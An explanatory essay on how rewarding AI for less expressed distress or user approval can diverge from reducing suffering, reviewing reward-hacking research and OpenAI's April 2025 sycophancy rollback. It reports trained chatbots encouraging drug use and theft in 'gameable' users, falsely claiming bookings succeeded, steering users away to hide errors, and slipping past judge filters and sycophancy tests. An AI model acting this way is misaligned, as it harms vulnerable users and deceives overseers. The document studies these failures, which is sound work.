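# When AI Is Rewarded for Less Expressed Distress Instead of Less Suffering

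## Distress, its expression and its causes

Distress is a broad word for bad feelings such as fear, grief, pain, worry and despair. Nobody can observe it directly in another person, so anyone trying to relieve it has to rely on outward signs. A nurse asks for a pain score from 0 to 10, and a therapist uses a symptom questionnaire. A chatbot company has its users' messages and ratings, and a record of whether they came back the next day. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about.

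The choice of proxy matters most when somebody rewards improvement in it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a system tries responses and repeats those that earn more reward, a number that training pushes upward. If the reward rises when people express less distress, training favours whatever makes them express less, and relieving their distress is only one of several ways to do that. A clinic with a satisfaction target is in a similar position, though it learns more slowly.

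*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Such uses make up a much smaller share of conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with the company's assistant as emotional or personal conversations of this kind.

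### From the cause to the score

Suppose a woman has fallen behind on her rent. The arrears are the cause of her distress, a term that covers any situation, illness, belief or habit that produces distress or keeps it going. Her felt distress is how bad she feels, whether or not anyone can tell. Her expressed distress is what she says, writes, shows or reports of it, for instance a message to a chatbot that she cannot cope. A program then reads the message and gives it a score, and the score becomes a reward:

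cause → felt distress → expressed distress → reward

A system can intervene at any point along this line. It can help her apply for a payment plan, which should in time ease her distress and, with it, the distress in her messages. It can soothe her for the evening without addressing the arrears. It can answer her complaint with a brisk remark about staying positive, after which she stops raising the subject. She is then masking, which means showing less distress than she feels, either deliberately or from habit. Or it can change only the reading, for example by steering the conversation to dinner plans before the program takes its last measurement, while she remains as distressed and as willing to say so as before.

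That last effect can occur without anyone planning it. Anthropic rated the tone of users' messages on a five-step scale from −1 to +1 and found that it was slightly more positive in the last three messages of a conversation than in the first three. But Anthropic notes in a footnote that people tend to open with the problem and discuss it in more neutral language later. This pattern alone could raise the score without anyone feeling better. The company says explicitly that it measured expressed language, not emotional states.

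Distress can also go unnoticed even when a person's words show it. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to script an everyday conversation of 21 user messages containing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When all five signs were in a single message, four of the six models tested (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met the support workers' standard for replies in 26–59% of conversations. When the same signs were scattered among the small talk, that fell to 3–6%. Two Claude models did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. The study didn't test scoring, but a scorer built on similar models might well miss the same signs.

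Buddhist ethics aims to end suffering, and it distinguishes suffering from its origin. In the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, an early discourse translated by Piyadassi Thera on Access to Insight, the Buddha says that suffering (*dukkha* in Pali) includes birth, aging, sickness, death, contact with the unpleasant, separation from the pleasant and not getting what one desires. He gives its origin as craving for sense pleasure, for existence or for non-existence. In his account, one has to know suffering fully and eradicate its origin. By this standard, keeping quiet about one's pain makes no progress, and an hour of comfort still leaves the craving to be eradicated. Craving also lies deeper than practical causes such as debt, so paying the rent removes a hardship without removing the craving.

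### Why ask people how they feel

Heart rate and sweating are harder to control than what people say, but they are poor guides to feeling. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, review decades of research on fear and find that what people report, what they do and how their bodies react often don't match. Some patients report intense fear while their heart rate stays normal or even low, and others show the reverse. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow a racing heart and steady trembling hands, do not necessarily reduce the anxiety. On the most optimistic estimates, self-report shares 27–28% of its variance with the other measures, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5.

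Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. The neuroscientists Fanselow and Pennington hold that a single brain structure, the amygdala, generates fear and drives the person's report, behaviour and bodily reaction. They argue that the report goes through additional processing that adds noise, making it "a less pure and objective measure of fear". Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues reply that the amygdala produces defensive reactions, which can occur without any feeling of fear, and that the word "fear" should refer to the feeling.

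Their argument relies on a strict definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-workers, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They argue that reports of fear vary because the experience varies, or because the mental processes just behind it do, while heart rate can vary without the experience. They conclude that self-report is the only valid indicator of felt fear. One can doubt the brain theory behind this and still accept the conclusion for practical purposes, since someone who wants people to suffer less cares about the feeling and wouldn't count a slower pulse as success if the person were still terrified.

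Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues answer the usual objection, that people know themselves badly, by arguing that the evidence for it concerns the causes of people's behaviour, or standing attitudes such as beliefs, and not their current experiences. They make exceptions for pathological cases and malicious deceit, but the second exception is too narrow, because it is not unusual for a patient to say "fine" without malice, just to avoid a fuss. If she says "fine" however she feels, changes in how she feels no longer change her answer, and by Borsboom's test the answer is no longer valid. A question that is a good measure in one setting can therefore be worthless in another.

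The review *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* calls self-reports "the only direct measure of subjective affective experience" and treats each one as a decision, in which the person weighs evidence, including sensations from the body, and settles on an answer. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* also treats self-report as primary, but based on the theory that the brain constructs emotions by sorting highly variable sensations into categories. If that theory is right, no facial expression or pulse pattern reliably identifies a feeling, so knowing what biases the reports matters even more.

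### What people tell depends on who will read it

Military screening offers some of the clearest evidence of such a bias. US soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to fill in a health assessment under their own names, and researchers gave infantry soldiers an anonymous survey at the same time. According to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, soldiers who answered anonymously were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems and say they needed help. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, pointed to worries about careers and what others would think. Both sets of answers date from the same weeks, so a change in how the soldiers felt is unlikely to explain the gap.

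A British trial found a narrower effect. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* covers 611 service personnel in Iraq, of whom 296 filled in a questionnaire that identified them and 315 an anonymous one. *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, a later review, describes the trial as randomised and reports that anonymity roughly tripled the odds of reporting full or partial signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (adjusted odds ratio 3.18). Only 20 people in the sample had probable PTSD, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Anonymity made no significant difference to the reporting of common mental disorders, which were far more frequent. People do not hide all symptoms equally, and they may fear the consequences of some diagnoses more than others.

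Civilians hold things back too, often with less at stake. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations in UK general practice in which only four patients raised every issue they had meant to. The rest tended to leave out worries about a possible diagnosis and facts about their social circumstances. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to AI for emotional support. The reason they gave most often was not wanting to burden others. A lack of professionals to talk to was not the main reason, since most were already receiving clinical care.

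People may tell a machine things they don't tell a friend or a doctor. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a clinical screening interview with an animated character on a screen. Those who believed the character was fully automated reported less fear of disclosure and showed sadness more intensely than those who believed they were dealing with a person. That candour probably depends on believing that nothing bad follows from what one tells a machine, and a system that reacts badly to complaints gives its users reason to stop believing this.

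### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics later used the remark against the Thatcher government's attempt to steer the economy with money supply targets. The popular version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied in 1997, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

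*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can arise when the goal is less felt distress and the proxy is less expressed distress.

Regressional Goodhart requires no bad behaviour from anybody. Imagine that a support service tries a hundred opening lines and keeps the one after which reported distress falls furthest. Write M for the fall in reported distress and G for the fall in felt distress, so that

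M = G + noise,

where the noise comes from passing moods and careless taps on a screen. The winning line is probably good, but it is probably lucky as well. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, then on average only half of any measured improvement is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that form part of the world they act in, considers it the easiest variant to beat, because one can estimate how unreliable the score is and discount it accordingly.

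Discounting works less well when a few of the errors are huge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. As they become more common relative to large real gains, selecting harder on the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful. Masking could produce such errors. If most people misstate their mood by about a point and a few hide nearly all their distress, the conversations with the largest apparent improvement will include many people who are hiding it.

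Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. Across ordinary conversations, fewer complaints may well go with feeling better, but a person who has not complained once in six months may be well or may have given up telling anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A 0-to-10 distress scale has a similar defect at the top, because someone who has answered 10 cannot report getting worse.

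In causal Goodhart, the party doing the measuring intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between a measure and what it is meant to track. One version closely fits masking. The feeling affects the report through the person's willingness to tell, and the system changes that willingness. The score improves while the feeling stays the same, and from then on the score carries little information about the feeling. In a cruder version, the system sets the measure directly, like a teacher who rewrites the grades. In a third version, the measure and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that stand in for human ratings during training, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system trained on ratings may learn to write long answers that are no better. Gratitude could become misleading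 in the same way. People whose problem has gone away feel better and also say thank you, but a chatbot could learn to elicit thanks without solving the problem.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with their own aims manipulates the proxy. The soldier who wants to protect his career adjusts his answers because he knows what the screening is for. Incentives can also create such aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A clinic whose income depends on low distress scores has a similar reason to coach its patients or turn away those unlikely to improve. A trained AI system can also manipulate the proxy. According to the 2022 study, its own models were too weak to do this, but later ones might not be.

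These variants overlap in practice. When a user hides her distress after a cold reply from the system, both the reply and her own decision have contributed, and the choice of label is not very important.

Current training runs show the same divergence in other fields. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training but later mostly reflects superficial marks of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded an extreme case in a model for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The experimenters deliberately built the proxy from surface features, so the run can't be used to estimate how often developers choose such poor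 proxies. The survey reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases in which the true reward falls, and here it only failed to rise. The run still counts as a Goodhart failure, because training improved the proxy without improving what it stood for.

### Three actions and what they earn

To see how this affects a system in training, suppose a user's felt distress is 8 out of 10 and she reports it truthfully at first. The system can do one of three things.

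The system can help with the cause by going through the unpaid bills with her. This is unpleasant, and her distress is at 8.5 when the session ends, but a week later, with a payment plan in place, it is at 5. The system can instead reassure her that everything will be all right, which lowers her distress to 6, but within a day it is back at 8. Or it can signal that her distress is unwelcome. She still feels 8, but from then on she reports 4 to this system.

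The reward is the drop in the reported number. The table shows the reward based on a report at the end of the session, a report to the same system a week later, and an independent measure a week later. The system cannot influence the independent measure, and she answers it honestly.

| Action | Session-end report | Same system, a week later | Independent measure, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the cause | −0.5 | +3 | +3 |
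| Reassurance | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal that distress is unwelcome | +4 | +4 | 0 |

When distress is scored at the end of the session, the only action that helps her lastingly is also the only one with a negative reward, so training will make the system less likely to take it. Scoring it a week later corrects the score for reassurance, but masking still scores higher than real help.

A little algebra explains why. Her report equals what she feels minus what she hides, so

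fall in report = fall in felt distress + increase in the amount hidden.

Delay gives the first term time to settle at its lasting value. The second term can stay the same for as long as she keeps using a system that discourages complaints.

Whether masking or help earns more depends on the particular numbers. If she had told the system 6 instead of 4, masking would have earned +2, and help would have earned more after a week. But a system can also do both. If it reduces her distress to 5 and teaches her to hide 4 points, she reports 1 and the reward is +7. Concealment adds to the score no matter how much the system helps, as long as her reported distress can go lower.

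Training on reported distress can also penalise a system for being easy to talk to. Suppose a user's distress is 8, but she has been telling everyone it is 4. If she comes to trust the system and says 8, the reward is −4, even though nothing in her life has got worse and she may be closer to getting help.

The first action, in which things feel worse or no better before they improve, has a rough parallel in therapy research. Patients in behavioural treatment for fear may first act more calmly and show fewer physical signs of fear, and only later report feeling less afraid, a pattern that Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues trace back to early clinical trials. Evidence for the third action is more indirect. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects complaints from chatbot users who took scripted refusals and crisis-line messages as rejection; some spoke of having to "fight with AI to get empathy".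 These complaints show that people can read a reply as unwelcoming, but not that they hid their distress afterwards. More relevant evidence comes from a study cited by Peart and colleagues, in which women described withdrawing from further help after dismissive or judgmental responses from their doctors.

The table leaves out the effect of users withdrawing. Users who leave file no reports, so if the unhappiest users leave, the average among those who remain improves. None of this has to be intended. If a system in training gives a slightly cooler reply to a complaint and the next message contains less complaining, the system's score rises and it becomes a little more likely to give the cooler reply again.

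## Chatbots trained on simulated users' feelings and approval

The woman with the unpaid rent was an invented example, but several research groups have trained chatbots on conversations about people's troubles. They used simulated users, which are language models that play a person during training or testing. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations about addiction or family conflict without exposing anyone to a chatbot that may be learning to do harm. However, the results depend on how well a language model imitates a person.

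### Training for a thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, since the ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training.

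Training on human feedback usually requires people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Real users see one answer, which they may or may not rate with a thumbs up or down. The experimenters therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes single answers labelled good or bad and makes the model more likely to produce the good ones and less likely to produce the bad ones. KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses.

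In each round of training, the current model held a batch of conversations with simulated users, and a rater model, told to take the user's perspective, scored each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings the rater was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. One pass of KTO on these two groups produced the model for the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

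The conversations took place in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, the user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, often with a wish to give in to it.
- In booking-assistance, the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- In action-advice, the user wonders whether to do something risky for the first time, and what she then does affects her later ratings.
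- In political-questions, the user asks about a political topic in a way that gives away her opinion.

Within a few rounds, the therapy-talk model was encouraging users to take drugs, steal or become violent when they seemed to want encouragement. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for her gambling. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

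This is a Goodhart failure, and the short length of the conversations contributed to it. Each Therapy-talk conversation consists of one message and one reply, so the rating cannot reflect the consequences of the advice. Williams and colleagues expect the same problem with real feedback, because people rate a reply immediately and the harm may come much later.

In the booking setting, which doesn't involve distress, the model learned something similar to suppressing a complaint. Users tended to give low ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. It also learned to question whether the user should go, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. A user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to complain, even though the booking tool is still broken.

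Training Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, produced the same pattern, so it isn't limited to one small model. It is less certain whether the pattern would occur with real users, since the study used only simulated ones. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. Those cases fit their results, but a handful of cases can't show that the training was to blame.

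### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first version of therapy-talk, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. The experimenters concede that this is unrealistic, because many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above approval of something they know is bad for them. So they divided the users into "gameable" ones, who could be won over by harmful means, and others, who gave sensible ratings. The chatbot saw short notes about each user, much like a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

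Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model trained with 10% gameable users switched between the two in response to the same message, depending on the notes about the user. In that message, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small hit would get him through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to go ahead. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it helped him look for some.

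The experimenters had this model write out its reasoning before each reply. In the harmful version, the stated goal was to help the man feel better, but the reasoning also mentioned validating his beliefs to keep him coming back. Williams and colleagues found that the written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who read it could be reassured by its concern for the user's feelings. Williams and colleagues also warn that such text may not reflect what actually produced the reply.

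In another version, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by a preference for red over blue, without mentioning gullibility. The model learned to exploit them even faster. The experimenters also gave both groups identical openings, so that the model could tell them apart only from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

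Average satisfaction is hard to trust as a measure of a system meant to reduce distress. If 2% of users always get harmful replies and the other 98% get good ones, overall satisfaction can still rise. The users who depend most on comfort may also give the ratings that most strongly reward it.

### Safety data and model judges as filters

Continued safety training reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk very little, even when its examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The experimenters took these examples from two public datasets in which people or models had judged which answers were helpful and harmless.

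They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter the conversations before each round of training, rejecting those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. One version judged conversations against a list of principles. Another scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected everything above 2. A third added the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down pile instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

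In therapy-talk, the judge worked roughly as intended, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than average. But the model still learned to give clearly harmful replies, even though its only positive examples were now borderline cases that the judge had rated harmless.

Filtering failed in a different way on the booking-assistance task. It stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often failed to flag this, even though it could see the error and its instructions explicitly described hiding errors from users as a form of deception.

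GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge would probably catch more of the subtle steering. I expect a stronger judge would help less in therapy-talk, where GPT-4o-mini had already removed most of the overt harm.

A filter would struggle to catch replies that discourage complaints. A judge couldn't point to anything harmful in a slightly cool reply to someone in distress, because the harm is in what the person leaves out of her next message.

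### Why sycophancy tests missed the change

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users beyond what is true or good for them. Williams and colleagues ran two standard published tests for it on their trained models. The first measures whether a hint about which answer the user believes changes the model's accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions. The second measures whether the model comments more kindly on poems, arguments and maths solutions when the user claims to have written them or to like them. They also tested the models for toxic language.

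The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the therapy-talk model with 2% gameable users showed no difference. This is probably because the model had learned to respond to a particular kind of user, such as a dependent person asking for permission to relapse, and no such user appears in a test of trivia and poetry.

The harm extended beyond the topics used in training. A model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings, so one might have expected the tests to show some trace of the change. Adding safety data made the tests even less informative, because scores improved while the harm in therapy-talk remained. Checking conversations like those used in training works better when the harm is overt, but usually only the company that trained the model has them.

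### Training on a simulated mood

A thumbs up measures approval, and one might hope that a reward based on the user's feelings would work better. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent built such rewards, which they call verifiable emotion rewards, and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

Their simulated users come from SAGE (short for Sentient Agent as a Judge), a system for testing the social skills of chatbots. Each user has a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that she must not state outright. After every reply, the simulator works out what the chatbot meant, whether the reply suits the hidden intention and how the user feels about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100 by up to 10 points, and writes the user's next message to match. A conversation lasts at most ten turns,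 although the appendix gives the number as eight. With e_T as the emotion score at the end, the reward is

r = e_T / 100.

The training set has 500 scenarios, spread over eight hidden intentions. In 66 of them the user wants to hear that she was not at fault, and in 57 she wants sincere praise for what she did, so about a quarter of the scenarios directly reward the chatbot for agreement or praise. But in another 66 she wants a critical analysis of the underlying problem, and in 58 she wants advice that will really help her out of her difficulties.

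On the Sentient Benchmark, which uses SAGE with 100 separate scenarios, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations ending with the user at the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But the same kind of simulator, running by default on the same DeepSeek-V3 model, produced both the training reward and the test score. The result shows that the model learned to please simulated users of this kind, including ones not encountered in training.

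Some evidence links SAGE's score to human judgement. Wang and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationship quality and with ratings of empathy in single replies. Both measure how the helper comes across, not whether anyone suffers less a week later. The simulator's instructions similarly define the emotion score as whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". A woman with rent arrears could therefore score 100 because she enjoyed the conversation, even if it did nothing to help with the arrears.

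The best model had to write out its thoughts before each reply. Models trained without this step tended to settle on safe, generic comfort such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". One of these models, trained with the same algorithm as the best model, scored 61.7, so stock phrases may produce a fair amount of simulated relief. Yet a separate model judge rated it highest of all for practical suggestions. Wang and colleagues think it made up for a weaker grasp of emotions by offering concrete help.

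All versions moved from solving problems towards empathising. Praise and deeper empathy became more frequent, while advice and analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues welcome this, and describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward keeps the model from exploiting. That seems too harsh a view of advice, since going through unpaid bills with a user is slow work and may be what they need. In the best model, though, advice went from lowering the user's score to raising it, so the model may have learned when to offer it.

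### Reasons to expect less reward hacking

One reason Wang and colleagues give for why their model should be less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward is that RLVER explains its scores. Many training runs use a reward model, a network that outputs a number without explaining it. In RLVER, each change in the score comes with written reasoning based on the simulated user's personality, goal and conversation so far. This makes the score easier to inspect, but it is "verifiable" in a weaker sense than in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. A language model's explanation of why an imaginary person feels better can be clear and still be wrong about how people react.

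They also rely on variety among users, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. This should help against crude tricks, but a model could get around it by treating different users differently, as the therapy-talk models learned to do.

Their last argument is that the best model didn't earn its score simply by writing more. Its replies were at first shorter than those of its counterpart without written reasoning, and they grew longer only after its scores had pulled ahead. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't rule out flattery or empty reassurance, which can be brief.

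### Rewarding progress and changing the criteria

RLVER gives a whole conversation a single reward, so a clumsy reply gets the same credit as the good ones around it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each turn for the progress it makes. Their simulated user starts with needs along three dimensions, which are being understood, having her feelings recognised and being helped to act. A judge model scores every reply on all three, and the scores update her remaining needs x, y and z. Her distance from having them all satisfied is

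φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and the reward for turn t is the fall in that distance,

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t.

If a simulated user's needs are at (3, 4, 0), their distance from zero is 5. A reply that brings them to (3, 0, 0) reduces the distance to 3 and earns a reward of 2. A useless reply on the next turn earns nothing, even though the user is still much better off than at the start.

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so the overall goal is still a good ending, but they change which replies get the credit. MICA also counts delayed effects by adding later rewards to each turn's own, discounted by 5% per turn. Suppose that raising a painful subject earns a reward of −0.5 now but makes possible a reward of 3 on the next turn. The total is then −0.5 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.35. MICA puts this total and the immediate −0.5 each on a standard scale and weights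 them equally in the training signal, so a reply that hurts at first can still score well.

This partly fixes the penalty for help that feels worse before it feels better, but only within the conversation. Conversations end after 15 turns for the smaller models and 30 for the larger ones, so relief that arrives a week later with the payment plan still earns no reward.

MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, the benchmark the researchers used to build their training environment. The model gained 2.7 and 1.3 points on two other tests of emotional intelligence. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two others changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, though this comparison can't rule out errors that all three judges share.

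Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, object that the criteria stay fixed even though someone may want reassurance at first and practical guidance later. In their method, CARE, a model writes a new marking scheme at every turn. The scheme sets weights for the same three dimensions and lists specific criteria under each, and a second model uses it to mark the reply. For a user facing a possible breakup, the weights were 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for recognising feelings and 0.25 for helping her act. This mark completely replaces RLVER's emotion score, so the reward is now based on the second model's opinion of the reply instead of an estimate of the user's mood.

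Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the Sentient Benchmark, using three newer models as judges. They also asked 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds to pick the best of three replies without knowing which system wrote each one. The CARE row shows the version built on RLVER.

| Method | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Score, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Score, GPT-5.5 as judge | Chosen as best by annotators |
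|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 23.9% |
| CARE | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 51.5% |

RLVER's scores here ranged from 46.5 to 65.0 depending on the judge, and they are not directly comparable with its original 79.2. The annotators, like all three judges, preferred CARE. They did not favour MICA over RLVER, although MICA led by 17 to 33 points in simulation. However, a vote for the best of three replies is weak evidence of how the other two rank.

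A better test of how closely CARE's criteria follow human preferences used 166 pairs of replies that people had compared. The reply people preferred scored higher under the marking scheme in 59.4% of cases and lower in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. Agreement was higher than before training but far below the near-perfect benchmark scores. The preferences also came from people reading the replies, who were not necessarily the people in distress.

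The learned weights favoured recognising feelings in the early turns and understanding from around turn 8. Helping the user act remained a minor component, although criteria that change during a conversation could in principle give practical help enough weight at the right moment. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

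### No simulated reward for hiding distress

RLVER's simulated users conceal their intentions, and Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulator whose users reveal less about themselves. A model judge estimated that these users expressed 63.6% of their emotions and needs, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary ones. The model with written reasoning scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark after training with the more demanding users, compared with 79.2 after training with the ordinary ones. The model without written reasoning scored only 19.8 after training with the more demanding users.

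But the reward comes directly from the emotion score inside the simulator, not from what the user shows. The earlier equation's term for the amount hidden therefore doesn't affect the reward. If a cold reply makes a simulated user stop complaining while her score stays at 20, the chatbot earns the same 0.2 as if she had kept complaining. This keeps the training from rewarding masking, but it also means the training can't show whether a chatbot would learn to cause it.

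MICA and CARE don't reward calmer messages either, since their judges score the chatbot's replies. In therapy-talk, the rating comes from the simulated user, but it measures approval, and the conversation ends before the user could start saying less. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training on short conversations.

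None of the four papers' main experiments tests whether a model can learn to make users hide distress. The therapy-talk and booking results make this plausible, because in both cases models found harmful ways to raise a rating without being asked to.

A simulator like SAGE could supply part of the missing evidence because it produces both a hidden emotion score and visible messages. Researchers could reward a chatbot for calmer messages and track the hidden score without training on it. If the messages became calmer while the hidden score stayed low, the chatbot would have learned to make simulated users hide their distress. The test would require simulated users that can fall silent after a cold reply, and researchers would need data from real people to check whether the simulated users do so as readily as a person would.

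## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, a signal much like the one Williams and colleagues had simulated the year before. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article quotes some of them by name. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

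### OpenAI's account

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was or how much weight it lost.

Changing only the weights on reward signals can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a frank reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but 3 points lower on users' ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the ratings, the frank reply scores higher overall by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points.

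The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the new reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in behavior the reward caused.

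Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of the experts who test each version by chatting with it said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against the good test results. It went with the test results and released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

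OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told the New York Times

In its two explanations, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but didn't say how they changed. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that OpenAI had already hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product.

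The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal test results. Even so, the employees' account suggests that people at the company had identified the problem more precisely than "slightly off" implies.

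OpenAI also rolled back only to a version from late March, known as GG, whose responses it described as more balanced. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why users might reward a model that fuels their anger

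OpenAI says the April model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Users may like such responses. For example, a man who is furious with his brother over a loan might ask whether he should cut off contact. If the chatbot agrees that his brother is exploiting him, he feels understood and may well give a thumbs up. If it suggests asking his brother what happened to the money, he may feel that it has taken his brother's side.

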